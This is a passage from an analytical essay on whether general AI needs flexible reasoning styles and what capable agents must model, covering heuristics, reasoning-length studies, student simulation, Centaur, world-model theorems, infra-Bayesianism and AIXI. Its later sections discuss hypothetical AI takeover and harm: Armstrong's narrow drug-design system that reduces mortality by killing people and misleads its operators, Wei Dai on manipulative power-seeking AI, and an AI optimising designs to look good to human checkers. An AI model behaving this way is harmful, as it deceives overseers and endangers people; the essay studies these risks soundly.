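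A system with only one cognitive style could therefore still be general, if that style worked in enough places. Its failures elsewhere would be gaps like our inability to echolocate. This is a good reply to the claim that a general system must have every style, but it is less convincing if a great many goals require the missing style, such as responding quickly with little information. Whether a system needs to be flexible then depends on how much it loses by sticking to one style. Researchers have measured this loss most carefully by comparing rules of thumb with fuller calculation.

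### When a simple rule beats a flexible model

Suppose we want to predict whether Germany or England will win a football match. Germany is higher in the league table, but England won its last match, is playing at home and has scored more goals recently. A rule called tallying counts the cues that favour each side, so it picks England by three to one. Another rule, take-the-best, ranks the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer. It follows the first cue on the list that favours one side and ignores the rest. If league position is the most reliable cue, it picks Germany.

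Linear regression is more flexible. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the products, using the weights that best fit past results. It also allows for overlap between cues such as league position and goals scored, since teams near the top of the league tend to score a lot of goals.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a data set, then used it to predict which of two cases in the other half had the higher value. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used every available cue, an average of 7.7.

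The usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. For example, suppose that a bus journey takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Someone who always estimates this average as 8 minutes has a bias of 2 minutes, so their squared error is always 4. Someone who times n journeys and takes the average has no bias, but their estimate varies with the journeys they timed, and its expected squared error is 16/n. This is 8 after two journeys, so the fixed estimate is better, but it falls to 1 after 16 journeys, which makes timing the journeys much better.

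Regression has a similar problem with small samples, because it fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data and found that take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 cases but lost when both learned from 100.

Gigerenzer and Peter Todd concluded that "too much information and too much information processing can hurt". Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton later added that this is true even if thinking takes no time or effort. If they are right, even an optimiser with unlimited computing power would sometimes do better to use a rule of thumb. That would be a strong reason to think general systems must be able to switch styles of reasoning.

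### Rules of thumb as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues argue that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. On their view, regression does badly on small samples because it effectively has no prior and so fits the data too closely, not because it uses too much information. It would do better if it combined all the data with suitable prior expectations.

The bus journey shows how this works. Instead of choosing between the assumption of 8 minutes and the average of the timings, one can take a weighted average of the two. If the timings get a weight of w, the expected squared error is (1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 16/n. With four timings the best weight is one half, which halves the error:

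| Journeys timed | Always assume 8 minutes | Average of the timings | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Parpart and colleagues did something similar for tallying. Their model gives each cue a weight, as regression does, but with the side each cue favours fixed in advance. Its prior favours weights close to zero, with a typical size of η (eta). If η is large, the prior has little effect and the model behaves much like regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the data barely affect the weights, which all end up at about 0.8 × η. The weights are then tiny but equal, so the model counts the cues on each side, as tallying does.

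A second model yields take-the-best in the same way. Its prior suppresses information about the overlap between cues, and the model follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal. When the prior becomes infinitely strong, it always makes the same choices as take-the-best.

They tested both models on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. In every one, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either the rule of thumb or regression. Regression beat tallying when both were given in advance which side each cue favoured, so tallying's earlier success depended partly on regression having to estimate this from the data, sometimes incorrectly.

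A general reasoner with the right prior therefore doesn't need separate rules of thumb, at least if computation is unlimited. It can also make the same choices as those rules. In the football example, a system that adds up weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the four cues, in order of reliability, picks Germany by 8 to 7. Such a system always makes the same choice as take-the-best, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones.

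The system with weights emulates only the behaviour of take-the-best, because it looks at all four cues while take-the-best stops as soon as it finds a difference. Stopping early saves work if someone has to find each cue by searching through old newspapers. Parpart and colleagues explicitly set this effort aside, and they accept that the brain may use rules of thumb because the better models are too hard to compute. Their result also assumes that the reasoner has a suitable prior. The best blend in the table depends on knowing that the assumption of 8 minutes is likely to be wrong by about 2 minutes.

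*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives take-the-best differently, by starting from a reasoner that is unsure how reliable its information is. Such a reasoner does best to consider cues in order of reliability and stop at a certain point. This procedure agreed with take-the-best in all 26,696 simulated decisions that met the conditions of the paper's theorem, and sometimes disagreed when the conditions didn't hold, as the theorem predicts. Here too, one general method produces the rule of thumb in the situations that suit it, so the reasoner doesn't need to keep the rule as a separate style of reasoning.

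### The cost of deciding how to decide

Switching between styles of reasoning itself takes time, which matters when a system's time is limited. Suppose that half of the problems are easy and half are hard. A quick rule takes no time and gets all the easy problems right but only half of the hard ones. A full calculation gets everything right but takes 10 seconds. Each right answer earns 10 points, and each second used subtracts 0.3 points.

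The quick rule earns an average of 7.5 points per problem, and full calculation earns 7. A system that used the rule for easy problems and calculation for hard ones would earn 8.5, but it first has to find out which kind each problem is. If this takes more than about 3.3 seconds, the delay loses more than the extra point gained, and the system would do better to use the quick rule every time.

The system could try to avoid this waste by first estimating whether it is worth finding out how hard the problem is. That estimate also takes time, as does deciding whether to make it. At some point, the system has to follow a rule without checking whether it is the right one. Hedge, the method for choosing between specialists, doesn't help because it runs every specialist in every round and so saves no effort.

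The obvious solution is to learn in advance when to think hard. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) mentions an agent that Jensen and colleagues trained this way in 2024. It learned when to plan, and it deliberated more in unfamiliar situations. The agent's behaviour varies, but a single trained rule determines how much it thinks, so both defenders and opponents of the view that general capability requires flexible reasoning can cite it.

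Language models that reason in writing before they answer face the same choice, and they often get it wrong. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that their accuracy often rises as their reasoning gets longer, then falls beyond a certain length. On trivial problems, they may write tens or hundreds of times as much as models without this kind of reasoning, for very little gain. Some keep reasoning even when a user has told them to answer directly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

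*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on understanding what other people believe and want, and found that limiting the length of their reasoning reduced failures. This suggests that long reasoning contributed to the wrong answers, and didn't just accompany them because the problems were hard. The models did best when they reasoned a moderate amount and adapted to the problem.

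### When written reasoning makes models worse

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse if they think in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested whether language models also do worse on these tasks when they use chain-of-thought, writing out their reasoning step by step.

In one task, the models saw 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. Strings that broke the rules differed from valid ones by a single letter, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of these problems, GPT-4o scored 94% when it answered directly, while o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with and without reasoning.

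In another task, the models had to pick out a face they had just seen from five similar ones. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, although for one of them the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%.

A third task was to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to learn all ten when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule instead of remembering the exceptions. When Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match the licence plates, the difference disappeared. The model could reason in a way that worked, but did not do so by default.

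Reasoning did not consistently harm the models on three other tasks that people do worse at when they think in words. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such problems from 53.2% to 93.9%. Reasoning made no significant difference when the models judged how full a glass must be for water to reach the rim at a given tilt. It mostly helped them choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, a task that overloads human memory but not a model's.

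These results are good evidence that a system's style can greatly affect its success. The models matched people only in their pattern of successes and failures, and on only half of the tasks, so the results aren't evidence that the models think as people do. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this.

Later work has found similar effects in newer models, though not everywhere. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given four examples and scored 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.886 with it on. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on most tasks. These comparisons are cleaner than the one between GPT-4o and o1-preview because each uses the same model with and without reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped models interpret what a speaker really meant, but sometimes led them to abandon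 a correct first answer about everyday physics.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) compared GPT-4o's written answers on a pattern-finding task with the probabilities it gave to possible next words. Its written answers were right 9% of the time, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, while the probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4% of the time. The study used small samples and only one version of the prompt, but the result suggests that a model can pick up a pattern that its explicit reasoning fails to use.

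Relying less on such patterns can also help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed up Liu and colleagues' results by testing models for implicit associations between social groups and traits. Reasoning reduced the models' bias by up to 91% in some settings. A policy of always or never reasoning would therefore have done badly on some of these tests.

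### Imitating people who know less

A system that could adopt any cognitive style should be able to reason like someone who knows less than it does. Researchers have tried to get language models to do this because simulated pupils would let them test lessons and tutoring programs without real children.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. More capable models were generally worse at imitating the pupils. Random guessing came closer to the spread of the real pupils' scores than any model did.

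*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox, and argues that a model can't "unknow" an expert's methods. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found the same problem when models imitated how beginners think. Real beginners are hesitant and leave things unresolved, while the models produced smooth, wordy and consistent explanations. Giving the models more context made this worse.

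A model can also imitate a pupil without role-play. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict in the third person what a particular pupil would do next. The model first summarised the pupil's record, then predicted what the pupil would understand about a new question and where they would go wrong. A fixed program turned this prediction into limits on the answer, such as a single step of reasoning with an error at a certain point.

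In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and comes back at 15. The trip takes 50 minutes, so the average speed is 12 metres a minute. The system predicted that a particular third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the real pupil did get the question wrong. Three versions of the same model that had to play the pupil all answered 12.

In tutoring conversations, this method reproduced real pupils' errors 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best alternative. On sets of test questions, it predicted whether the real pupils would get a question right with 61% to 75% accuracy, compared with at most 53% for role-play. The pupils in the 75% case answered 83% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a right answer would have done better, with 83% accuracy. But such a program would never reproduce a mistake or distinguish between pupils.

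Jiang and colleagues explain that a model must suppress its knowledge to role-play a pupil but can use it to predict one, because predicting where a pupil will go wrong requires knowing the right solution. Similarly, good teachers can't forget how to multiply, but they can often tell which mistake a child is about to make. Prediction emulates the pupil's behaviour to some extent without copying the process behind it, much as Yudkowsky's maximiser would predict the behaviour of people in pain without feeling pain itself.

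Other researchers have tried to imitate the process more closely. Young readers can hold only a few ideas in memory at once, so Balog and Bakken built a simulator in which a model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text and then answers the questions using only those statements. This made the results noticeably more realistic. It reproduces one feature of how children read, but the model still reasons about the statements in its own way. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and changes the model itself, making it lose knowledge that it can then relearn. In both cases, the imitation depends on a restriction that people built into the system, not on the model's ability to adopt another style when told to.

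### A model of human choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to imitate human reasoners. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote the experiments as text and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice.

Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made was about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some new experiments, including a version of a familiar game with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

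That game is a useful test of cognitive style. A player looking for treasure chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other one. Suppose the first spaceship makes one of its rare trips to the second planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who acts from habit will choose the same spaceship again, because it led to a reward. A player who plans will choose the other spaceship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people act from habit, some plan and some do a mixture of both. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its games showed the same range.

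A single system therefore produced behaviour typical of several styles, but this doesn't show that it used them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results the "ascription fallacy". They gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship game, without training them on it, and some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

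Critics have also questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur mostly ignored the new instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data. But ignoring the instruction was sensible, because Centaur's task was to predict what people had done, and the text still included their earlier choices, which didn't follow it. It is more worrying that in two of the four experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text contained only the earlier choices.

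Oh and Gobet tested this suspicion more widely, using smaller models they had trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice with general placeholders. The models then lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. This makes it unlikely that such models only continue patterns in people's earlier choices. But Oh and Gobet say the models are not theories of cognition, because they don't explain how anyone makes a choice.

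Differences in process can also show up in behaviour. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that cognitive scientist Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's memory and reaction times very different from a person's. According to a press report quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a millisecond. Centaur lacks the memory limit that makes people forget digits, so it resembles people only in situations similar enough to those in its training data.

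Musslick (2025) argues that a program for simulating participants in experiments doesn't need to explain how people think, just as AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure without modelling how the protein folds. This is reasonable, but he also expects such a program to work for experiments nobody has tried yet, and Bowers's results suggest that those are the cases where a process unlike human thinking is most likely to lead to wrong predictions. Similarly, Oh and Gobet found that their models with about a billion parameters or fewer could match a 70-billion-parameter one on familiar experiments, but larger models were clearly better on new ones.

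### The flexibility that general capability requires

A generally capable system has to respond differently to different conditions, but it can do this with one way of reasoning. If it is estimating how long a bus journey takes, it should rely mostly on its prior expectations after timing two journeys and mostly on the timings after timing 16. A single formula for combining expectations and timings does both. Someone who saw only the system's answers might think it had switched from a rule of thumb to careful measurement.

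A system with limited time also needs some control over how much it thinks. In the example with easy and hard problems, a system without this control could earn at most 7.5 points, however good its rule or its calculation. The control can be a habit learned in advance, and it can be useful without being perfect. Current language models have only some of this flexibility. GPT-4o could learn the vehicles quickly while reasoning, but only after somebody told it what to look for. A more capable system would have worked that out for itself.

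General capability doesn't require specifically human cognitive styles or the ability to think like someone else. A model that can't convincingly play a 10-year-old may still teach one well if it can predict the child's mistakes. The exceptions are goals that depend on the reasoning process itself, such as explaining how children read or passing an inspection of one's own program. A general system could meet many of these goals by building a separate program with the right limits, as Balog and Bakken did for young readers, without reasoning that way itself.

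## How a capable system misjudges what it does not model

A system that teaches a 10-year-old by predicting the child's mistakes needs a world model that covers 10-year-olds. It may have no model of the child's parents, and whether that matters depends on its task. Several recent theorems set a minimum on how much of the world a competent agent must model. An agent can be ignorant of things outside that minimum without its behaviour showing it, and sometimes the agent has no way of finding out.

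### What competence forces a system to model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Before the agent decides, someone may change the world, for instance by curing a disease or masking a symptom, and the agent knows what was changed. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides well after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, which specifies what causes what and how strongly. The agent could not decide this well from correlations alone. Coughing and lung infections go together, for example, but suppressing a cough doesn't cure the infection.

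The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor who can't see symptoms scores a point for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone. We tell the doctor that we have infected a random share q of the patients. If a share p would have been ill anyway, the share now ill is q + (1 − q) × p, and a good doctor starts treating when this passes one half. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating the procedure after making every patient smoke shows how much smoking raises the risk.

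If the agent's decisions are slightly suboptimal, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causes. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the world, so it doesn't cover most of what agents do.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and studies agents that pursue goals over many steps. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

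Suppose a robot can press a switch that turns on a light 30% of the time. We ask it to press the switch 100 times, and its first action commits it to a bet that the light will turn on either at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is 10 and on "at most k" when k is 50. It changes its bet when k is about 30, so an observer who sees only its bets can work out that the switch works about 30% of the time.

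If the true probability is P, the error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 presses has a depth n of 201, because each press adds two sub-goals to the initial commitment. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 presses, it is within about half a point.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error.

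Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests. He also shows that an agent that can't see everything must remember whatever distinguishes situations that call for different bets.

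### What the theorems leave open

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test. Richens and Everitt's causal model covers only the variables that influence the agent's score. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, even if it always chooses the best action.

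The robot can also fail to learn about rare events. If pressing the switch starts a fire one time in 1,000, the bound for 100 presses allows an error of about 0.33 percentage points, which is more than three times the probability of a fire. The robot could meet the theorem's standard while acting as though fires never happen. Because the theorem assumes that the robot can always return to any state, it doesn't apply to a fire that destroys the robot.

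Leaving things out of a model is often good design. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues prove that an agent able to carry out a set of intentions must model the actions involved, but need not model everything else. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, a partial model earned more reward than a full one because the robot wasted less of its search on hopeless actions, such as trying to pick up a block across the room.

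Somebody or something has to decide which actions an agent should ignore as hopeless. If the agent never considers an action, being able to predict its effects perfectly doesn't help. In one test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave a robot a perfect simulator and varied only the accuracy of its list of actions worth considering. When the robot had little time to search, mistakes in the list led to catastrophic failures.

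### Confidence in a false hypothesis

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, does not guarantee that an agent whose predictions go wrong will notice that its model has left something out.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. The reasoner gives them equal weight at first, and then sees 50 heads and 50 tails. The probability of this sequence is 0.3^50 × 0.7^50 under the first hypothesis and 0.8^50 × 0.2^50 under the second. The ratio is (0.21/0.16)^50, or about 800,000, so the reasoner is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time.

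Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and starts with equal odds on each. Bayes' rule correctly moves weight to 30%, which predicts the tosses better because it is closer to the true 50%. More data makes the reasoner more confident in this false hypothesis. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 30% are about 10^59 to 1. The reasoner will then pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and at that price it loses an average of 20 cents a toss.

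This is misspecification, which means the truth is not among the hypotheses a reasoner considers. Data can often correct a bad prior, which gives the truth too little weight, but here the truth has no weight to increase. If the reasoner had given a fair coin a weight of one in a million, the odds would favour it by about 75 to 1 after 100 heads in 200 tosses.

The reasoner could also check whether its favourite hypothesis fits. A coin that lands heads 30% of the time would give 50 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 45,000 attempts. Seeing that many heads is a strong sign that something is wrong, but the check doesn't provide an alternative hypothesis. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem for any computable coin by considering every computable hypothesis. A real system can't do that, and it is much smaller than the world it has to predict.

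### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to provide guarantees for agents that can't describe the world exactly. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every possible event, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability assignments. The agent doesn't have to decide between them. It judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set and picks the action for which that value is highest.

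For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the chance of heads is always between 40% and 60%, and may change from toss to toss. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is then worth at least 40 cents, and so is a ticket on tails. The agent will buy either ticket at 35 cents but neither at 45, so it avoids the bets that ruin the Bayesian.

A hypothesis can also describe only part of the world, such as "every second toss is heads", with no restriction on the other tosses. An agent that learns this can bet on every second toss and skip the rest. Roughly, if the truth lies anywhere in one of the agent's sets, and the agent can recover from its early mistakes, it is guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as the best worst-case result any strategy could achieve for that set.

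Updating is harder than in the ordinary theory. If an agent simply applies Bayes' rule to each member of a set, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by having each member also record the utility at stake in outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

The truth still has to be in one of the sets. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, an agent that allows only for 40% to 60% has no guarantee. Widening the range to between 0% and 100% would cover every coin, but no ticket would then be worth anything in the worst case, so the agent would never bet. Even with the narrower range, it turns down 45-cent tickets that are really worth 50 cents. This caution does little harm when the agent can safely decline to bet, but a doctor with a dying patient has no safe way to decline, because the worst case of doing nothing is also terrible.

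### An agent missing from its own world

AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is not itself computable, so none of these environments can contain it. Each one receives actions from outside and returns observations and rewards. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its choices come from a machine that a falling anvil could crush, and critics such as Yudkowsky have suggested that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen.

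AIXI gives some weight to environment programs in which reward is zero forever after the anvil falls, which a defender could argue is close enough to death. But AIXI can never have observed its own destruction, so it has no direct evidence for these programs over ones in which the anvil does no harm. Watching anvils crush other machines would help only if AIXI generalised from those machines to itself, and none of its hypotheses correctly describes what it has in common with them.

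In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that AIXI's existing mathematics can represent the agent's death. The probabilities that AIXI's mixture gives to possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the researchers interpreted the shortfall as the chance that there will be no next observation because the agent is dead. Death then counts as a reward of 0.

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and death counts as 0, an agent that expects 0.5 a step for ten steps compares 5 with 0 and avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, its preferences among lives of equal length stay the same, but it now compares −5 with 0 and prefers to die. Martin and colleagues also proved that the agent becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives. This confidence is reasonable for dangers it has been exposed to, but could be misplaced when it meets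 a new one.

Other repairs put the agent inside the world. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the environment runs the agent's program and might therefore change or delete it. Their theory defines the best program to start with, but someone outside the world would have to find it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and others used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. With it, a version of AIXI can reason about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, though no ordinary computer could run such an agent.

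Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which hands control to mentors when it predicts trouble, is a more modest solution. It can avoid anvils without understanding why they are dangerous, as long as its mentors avoid them.

### Narrow systems with dangerous skills

AIXI's blind spot mainly endangers AIXI itself, but Stuart Armstrong's *An example of deadly non-general AI* (2014) describes a system whose blind spots endanger everyone else. The system designs medicines and models only biology and epidemiology. Its goal is to reduce human mortality in 50 years' time. Its drugs must pass regulatory approval, which its designers have represented as a few years with no deaths and some improvement in health.

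The system could meet this goal with a drug that works well for a few years and then causes sterility or death. It might make the drug interact with common cold and flu viruses so that it also reached people who had never taken it. If only a hundredth of the population were left after 50 years, there would be roughly a hundredth as many deaths. The system would not need to deceive anyone or plan for resistance, and it could be worse than any human at everything except designing drugs.

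Commenters on the post objected to the goal because mortality in medical statistics is deaths divided by population, so killing people early wouldn't obviously reduce it. They also argued that a sensible designer would measure the risk of death for people already alive. Changing the measure would help, but only if someone notices the flaw before using the system.

A better objection was that a system with no model of minds has no reason to hide its plan, so its operators could ask for a full description, see the problem and change the goal. Armstrong answered that the system might print a drug design and a list of estimated improvements, and nobody would realise that "reduced mortality" meant everyone was already dead. Another commenter asked how such a system could understand a request for a full explanation. It can't lie on purpose, but it could still mislead its operators because it can't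 tell what they would want to know.

In a companion post, *Another type of intelligence explosion* (2014), Armstrong considers how such a system might become more dangerous. People usually imagine an AI suddenly improving at something it already does, which Armstrong calls a gain of aptitude. Developers can watch for this by tracking its scores. In a "gain of function" explosion, a system that is already superhuman in one area acquires a little ability in others. It might still be worse than an average person in all the new areas, so nobody would raise the alarm. Yet under the product rule in Armstrong's toy model, which multiplies a mind's abilities together, going from (100, 5, 5) to (100, 10, 10) quadruples its power.

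One commenter suggested regularly testing every AI in many areas. A narrow system should fail nearly all of the tests, and an unexpected pass would be a warning. This is easy and sensible, but it works only for areas that somebody thinks to test. Another commenter doubted the scenario, arguing that a program that translates a thousand languages won't suddenly learn to build nuclear weapons.

People who want AI to cure diseases without the risks of general AI need to know whether narrow training keeps a system narrow. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, discusses a science AI trained on a restricted database. The institute thinks this system might find cures for cancer before showing any warning signs. But the institute expects that a large enough version would develop its own goals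 anyway, partly because general intelligence is useful for some medical problems.

A human user can also supply the abilities a narrow system lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert doesn't need a general AI to develop a biological weapon, only a model with strong biological skills. Wei Dai had similarly argued, in the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, that combining a purely narrow tool with a human produces the kind of lopsided mind that Armstrong described.

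Wei Dai worried mainly about a mind that is very good at manipulating people and taking power but "stupid about what to do once it takes over". Taking power and using it well are different skills, and the first may be easier to build. When someone asked whether a narrow AI could protect us by stopping all competing AIs, Dai replied that any system able to do this could probably also be used as a weapon against a country's infrastructure, and that governments or terrorists would eventually get hold of it.

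Narrowness also has weaknesses that people could exploit. One commenter observed that a narrow system can try only one way of taking over, which has to work, while a general system can search through many. This is less reassuring if the narrow system is a drug that has already spread.

### People the score leaves out

A system can also harm people without any plan to take power. A medical AI that chooses treatments only to maximise survival would always choose a treatment with a 91% chance of survival and months of severe pain over one with a 90% chance and no pain. Pearce would say that the system can't understand the pain, but it might not even have a variable for it. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a model only of what affects the score, and pain doesn't affect the score in this case.

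If patients in pain abandon their treatment and die, pain affects survival, and a competent system will have to model it. But it will model pain only as a cause of leaving treatment, so a drug that made patients too drowsy to leave would solve its problem as well as a painkiller would.

Even a system that takes pain into account may overlook some people's pain. If it judges pain by what patients say, it will underestimate the pain of those who can't speak. Nayebi's results require only good average performance, which can hide this error. If 1% of patients can't speak, a system could fail all of them and still have an average shortfall of only 1%.

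Adding a variable for pain helps if designers know it is missing and can measure it, but this doesn't help with an experience that nobody has thought to ask about. A better world model would not help by itself either, since a system that predicts pain perfectly may still give it no weight.

### Keeping minds out of the model

Some researchers have proposed an AI that deliberately doesn't model people in detail. Yudkowsky called one version a "behaviorist genie". It would understand matter and technology well but could represent minds only with a limited set of approved models. This would make it less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and less likely to model a person in such detail that the model itself suffers.

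Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a further reason in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city and people then check the design. If the AI has a good model of those people, it may have optimised the design to look good to them, so their approval is weak evidence that it is good. Their judgement is a more independent check if the AI has no such model.

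An AI restricted from modelling minds can't anticipate that patients will misuse a drug or misunderstand a warning. It also can't learn much about what people want, and Yudkowsky accepted that this would rule out many obvious ways of making AI safer. Armstrong's medicine system already has this restriction, which is partly why it can't explain its plan.

Preventing a system from modelling people may also be hard. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a specialised AI could predict human behaviour from statistics alone, without modelling any individual mind. But Kumar and Garrabrant note that almost any data produced by people contains information about how people think. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also suggests that if an agent is reliably good at long-term goals that depend on how people respond, its choices already contain a model of those responses. Designers would therefore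 have to restrict the system's goals as well as its data. For example, an AI might be able to design solar panels without a model of minds, but it would need one to negotiate their sale.

### What models have learned from their data

Designers can restrict what goes into a model, but it is difficult to tell what the model has learned from it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

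Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The model's predictions matched a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples, and some of these formulas did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

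They found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models on the moves of millions of games, then asked one to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the original training never required the model to tell such boards apart, which is the gap Nayebi describes.

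These results are consistent with the theorems, which are about agents that succeed at many different goals. The planetary model had one task, which it could do without modelling forces. It was also a small model trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about how well today's largest models represent physics.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with no information before training about which bins were next to each other, and its map of space was still poor after training. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data to make the model more robust to small errors.

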